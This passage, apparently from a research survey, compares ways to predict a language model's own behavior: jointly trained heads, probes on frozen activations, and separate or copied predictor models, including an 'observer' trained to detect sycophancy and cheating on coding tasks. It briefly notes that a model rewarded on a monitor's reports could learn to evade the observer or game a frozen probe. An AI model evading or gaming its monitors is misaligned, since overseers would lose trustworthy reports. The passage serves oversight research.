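The gains were much smaller with the more varied questions, and on two of the four datasets, one on everyday ethics and one on law, they came from changes in the model's answers. The simulator without the reasoning also improved. Hase and Potts describe this as the answers becoming more consistent, and count it separately from improvements in the reasoning. Their comparison doesn't show whether training rewarded the change or it was drift. Accuracy on the questions, which this training did not reward, usually fell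 by 1 or 2 points.

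## Leaving the prediction to a separate head, probe or model

Snapshots, penalties and token masks all use the same weights for the prediction and the behavior, so the behavior can still change. A developer can prevent this by giving the prediction its own weights and training only those.

Predictors differ in how much they share with the behaving model. A head is a small extra output layer that reads a network's internal activity, and the trunk is the rest of the network, which also produces the ordinary answers. A probe is a similar small reader, often just a weighted sum, that a developer fits to activations recorded from a finished model. The predictor can also be a different model that learns from a record of the behavior. The arrows below trace the gradient of the prediction loss:

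- Head trained together with the network: loss → head → trunk, so the behavior can change
- Head or probe on frozen activations: loss → head or probe → stop
- Different model: loss → the other model's weights → stop

A jointly trained head therefore doesn't protect the behavior. With stored labels, the behavior can drift. If the labels depend on the network's current activity and gradients can flow through them, training also rewards making the behavior easier to predict, as in the small networks of Premakumar and colleagues. A stop-gradient between the trunk and the head fixes both problems. The trunk can then keep learning from other objectives while the head adapts to it.

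### A head that predicts what the model knows

A separate head can easily be mistaken for a separate predictor, as an early and influential example shows. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) added a head that estimates the probability that a model will answer a question correctly. They first had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. For a question it got right 20 times, the training data contained 20 copies labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They trained with log loss, a proper scoring rule, so the best output for that question is two thirds.

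Fine-tuning updated the entire model along with the head. Because the labels were stored, training did not reward the model for becoming more predictable, but nothing prevented its behavior from drifting.

The table shows the AUROC with which the head of a 52-billion-parameter model separated questions the model usually got right from the others. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

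| Test questions | Head trained on trivia | Head trained on trivia, arithmetic, missing words and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Grade-school math | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The trivia-trained head worked to some extent on every task, but its probabilities were often badly off. On the missing-word task, it gave low scores to nearly everything. It did respond sensibly to new information in the prompt. For a question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, its probability rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article with the answer.

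Kadavath and colleagues also checked whether the head had learned about its own model or only about which questions are hard. They compared two models with the same architecture but different training data. On questions that only model A answered correctly, A's head gave an average probability of 46%, against 41% on questions that only B answered correctly. B's head showed a similar difference in the other direction. The heads had therefore learned a little that was specific to their own models.

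### Probes on frozen activations

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) trains only a probe and leaves the model unchanged. In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to choose between two statements about osteoclasts, a type of bone cell. It writes an explanation, whose opening words fit either option, and then answers B. The probe has to predict that answer before the model writes anything, using the activations at the last token of the prompt in the 18th of the model's 32 layers. It is trained on such activations paired with the answers the model went on to give.

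Some answers depend on how the explanation turns out, so Ashok and May let the probe abstain. On held-out examples, they look for the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the predictions that meet it are right. For example, if 440 of the 500 predictions with a confidence of 0.7 or more are right (88%), 0.7 is too low. If 364 of the 400 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 or more are right (91%), 0.8 is acceptable. When the probe's confidence is below the threshold, the model writes its answer as usual.

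Ashok and May base this on conformal prediction, a statistical method that guarantees error rates when new inputs resemble the held-out ones. The standard theorem doesn't quite cover their rule, although they describe their error bound as provable. The theorem bounds how often the true outcome falls in a set of predicted outcomes, averaged over all inputs. Their rule uses only the confident predictions, and a threshold that gives 90% accuracy on one sample can give less on the next. On one test of whether the model would follow a required format, accuracy was as low as 84%, so the 90% is better understood as a target.

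The probe was confident about some behaviors much more often than others:

| Behavior | Share of cases in which the probe made a prediction |
|---|---|
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% |
| Declining an unanswerable question | 15% and 44% (two datasets) |
| Breaking a required JSON format | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third |
| Giving a low-confidence answer | About 4% |

Ashok and May also used the probe to save computation. When the probe was confident, they returned its prediction instead of having the model write out its reasoning. Across 27 classification datasets, this reduced computation by 65% on average and lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. The conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* adds that a warning system based on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by 91%.

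Freezing the trunk keeps the model's weights fixed, so training the probe can't push the model to become more predictable or cause its behavior to drift. But a system that acts on the probe's prediction can still change what happens. A user may receive the probe's guess instead of the model's answer, or the system may block a request that the model would have fulfilled. To check the probe later, a developer would need some cases in which the model runs regardless of the prediction.

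The probes did worse when the model's outputs were long, and they were close to random at predicting whether a multiple-choice answer would be wrong. Ashok and May suggest that a linear probe can't detect information the model lacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted correctness from frozen activations in models of similar size, using questions without answer options.

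A probe of this kind also reads one prompt at a time. Blandfort and Pawar found that learning to predict single responses taught models almost nothing about their general tendencies, so a developer who wants to predict a tendency would have to run the probe on many prompts and average the results. This takes little computation because the model only has to read the prompts.

### Does a model predict itself better than an outsider can?

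Training a separate model to predict a model's behavior doesn't change that behavior. If the original model has no privileged access to itself, a separate predictor trained on the same record loses no accuracy, so there is little reason to accept the drift from training the model to predict itself. If it does have such access, the developer has to weigh the lost accuracy against the drift avoided. The usual test for privileged access is to train both predictors on the original model's behavior and compare their accuracy. Binder and colleagues used this test to argue that models have such access.

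In their study of prompt edits, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does, and found no advantage for self-prediction. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 claims about Qwen and, separately, on the same number about Llama. Each claim was that a particular edit would change how often a particular behavior occurred. It counted as true if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it moved the rate by at most 15. On more than 1,300 new claims about each model, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on either model's behavior and saw only the transcript, did about as well as the trained predictors or slightly better.

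Giving an outside model access to the activations didn't help either. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus three tools that translate activations into words or labeled features. Its AUROC on claims about Gemma-3-27B was 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. Gemini-3.1-Pro's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with one of the tools. The tools' descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behavior but almost never identified one as the cause of the other. The activations might still contain this information in a form that these tools don't extract.

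Li, Guo and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion with the same two model families in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). In one task, a model had to predict how an answer would change after the researchers overwrote some of the activations that produced it. In another, it had to predict the effect of removing a hint from a multiple-choice question. The table gives the share of fully correct predictions.

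| Task | Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwritten activations | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Overwritten activations | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% |
| Removed hint | Qwen3-8B | 62.7% | 14.6% |
| Removed hint | Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2% | 33.1% |

In the last row, Qwen predicts Llama almost twice as well as Llama predicts itself, so a developer who needs a predictor for Llama would choose Qwen. Li and colleagues still see a form of privileged access, because each model predicts itself better than it predicts the other. This is a reasonable argument that something about the match between predictor and target helps. If the targets differed only in difficulty, both models would predict the same one better. But Llama's part of the evidence is weak, because its guesses about the new answer were no better than chance after training.

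Li and colleagues' main experiments test a different skill, which is describing what triggers activity along particular directions in a model's activations. The score is the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the real activity and the activity that the description implies. On Llama-3.1-8B's activations from ordinary text, Llama-3.1-8B itself scored 49.7 and Qwen scored 21.1. Llama-3.1-70B scored 12.6, or 33.8 if the researchers first taught it a translation between the two Llama models' activations. So the outside models did worse partly because they received the data in an unfamiliar format.

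The older Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, statistically indistinguishable from self-description. This suggests that similarity to the target matters, rather than identity with it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) discusses a similar finding for output prediction, where models predicted similar models better but had no further advantage when predicting themselves. Lindsey concludes that models are best at modeling themselves because they can use their own learned abstractions, but that this doesn't require awareness of their own processing.

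Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested models without fine-tuning them. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks:

- predicting a given word of one's next reply
- predicting one's choice in an ethical dilemma before reasoning about it
- working out which of five similar questions produced a reply
- guessing a secret word from clues that another run of the same model wrote

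On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models did (p = 0.021). This is evidence that some self-specific ability exists before any training in self-prediction. It is weaker evidence about how much accuracy is lost by using a separate predictor, because the other models had no record of the target's behavior to learn from, and an outside predictor normally would. Naphade and colleagues also describe comparing each model with the average of the others, whereas a developer could pick the best one.

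*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports the largest recent performance gap between a model that judges its own behavior and separate models that judge it. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which answers questions about what the assistant did or will do. The assistant never sees these answers. In five tests, which included detecting sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the observer had a mean AUROC of 0.907, while two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. A more capable outside model without this training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts, so it is a better benchmark than the two trained models. The observer's lead over it is about 0.08, and that lead disappears when both models reason before answering (0.823 against 0.822).

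The observer shares weights with the assistant, so training it also shifted the assistant's responses. The researchers regularly trained the assistant back toward the original model's outputs, which preserved its abilities but did not prevent the shift. When they asked the new assistant directly about its conduct, the AUROC was 0.892, up from 0.776. They can't tell how much of that gain came from better self-reports and how much from behavior that had become easier to judge. The outside monitor improved only from 0.828 to 0.848, which suggests that the behavior becoming easier to judge was not the main cause.

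### Why the results conflict

A model's activations may carry information about its own correctness that another model's activations lack, even when average results don't show it. Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of another model reading the same question. Over all questions, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But the two models were right or wrong together on 75% to 80% of the questions, so a probe that had learned when the second model succeeds would usually be right about the first one too. When only one of the models was right, the first model's own activations were better by about 5% on factual questions but no better on math problems.

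This is plausible, since two models can store different facts but tend to find the same calculations hard. It may also apply to Karvonen and colleagues' result if Qwen and Llama react similarly to most prompt edits, though Karvonen and colleagues did not test the cases where the models differ. They also suggest that privileged access may be fragile, or that it may appear only after a model has learned its general habits, which takes more data when the questions are diverse. Li and colleagues' results on describing activations count against this last explanation. With less than 1% of the training data, Llama had already reached 71% of its final score on itself, while Qwen had reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

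General ability can also outweigh whatever access a model has to itself. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict whether Llama3-70B's answers were correct, and did so better than Llama3-70B itself. Zeng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to estimate how often a changed prompt would flip an answer. Their Qwen model could predict Llama's behavior better than Llama could, but another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed an advantage for self-prediction.

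Explanations in a model's own words may be an exception. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much an explanation helps a third model predict behavior. A model's explanations of itself helped more than explanations by models from other families, even when those models were stronger. The explaining models needed no special training, so their behavior stayed the same.

The evidence that models have some advantage in predicting themselves seems good, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on the question, and a stronger separate predictor can often make up for it. The best current estimate is that using a separate predictor loses almost no accuracy on the effects of prompt edits, but a substantial amount on questions about a model's internal activations.

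### Using a copy as the outsider

A developer can also use privileged access without training the model that people use. Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and fine-tuned a copy to explain it. The copy starts with the same knowledge and internal format, and training it can't affect the original's behavior.

A separate predictor need not take up much memory. With LoRA, the developer stores only the added weights and switches them on for predictions and off for ordinary answers. The observer's added weights could also be switched on and off this way, but the model would then have to process the transcript a second time for each question, because the assistant's activations would no longer be the ones the observer had trained on.

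The copy can still drift and end up describing its own behavior better than the original's, as happened with Blandfort and Pawar's Llama. A drift penalty like the one Guo and colleagues used might help.

### What separation costs in use

The deployed model can't report what an outside predictor has learned. If a patient asks whether their own suggestion swayed the model's diagnosis, the model gives its untrained answer, even if a probe on the same activations could give a better one. The model also can't use the probe's estimate, for example to look something up when its answer is likely to be wrong. The developer could add the estimate to the prompt, but the estimate could then influence the behavior it predicts.

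A probe also depends on the activations it was fitted to. After a safety update or any other fine-tuning, the same activation may mean something different, so the developer has to collect new labels and refit the probe. Ashok and May found that fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough, which takes little work for short answers but not for long agent tasks. A separate model that reads only transcripts doesn't depend on the activations, but it also becomes outdated when the target model changes. Self-predictions sometimes adjust to such changes without new labels, as they did in Guo and colleagues' experiments, which neither a probe nor an outside model can do.

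Most heads and probes predict only one thing. A probe for refusals gives no information about sycophancy, and Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained head was of little use on a task that involved filling in missing words. Separate language models are more flexible because they can take questions in ordinary language. Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations, have this flexibility and also have access to the target's internal activity. In the tests of the observer, they had a mean AUROC of 0.796, which was lower than that of the outside model that only read the transcript.

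The protection also ends if a developer rewards the behaving model for what the predictor reports. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises against using the observer's reports this way, since the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Freezing a probe doesn't remove this danger, because the reward would still push the model toward activations that the probe classifies as good behavior, whether or not the behavior had improved.
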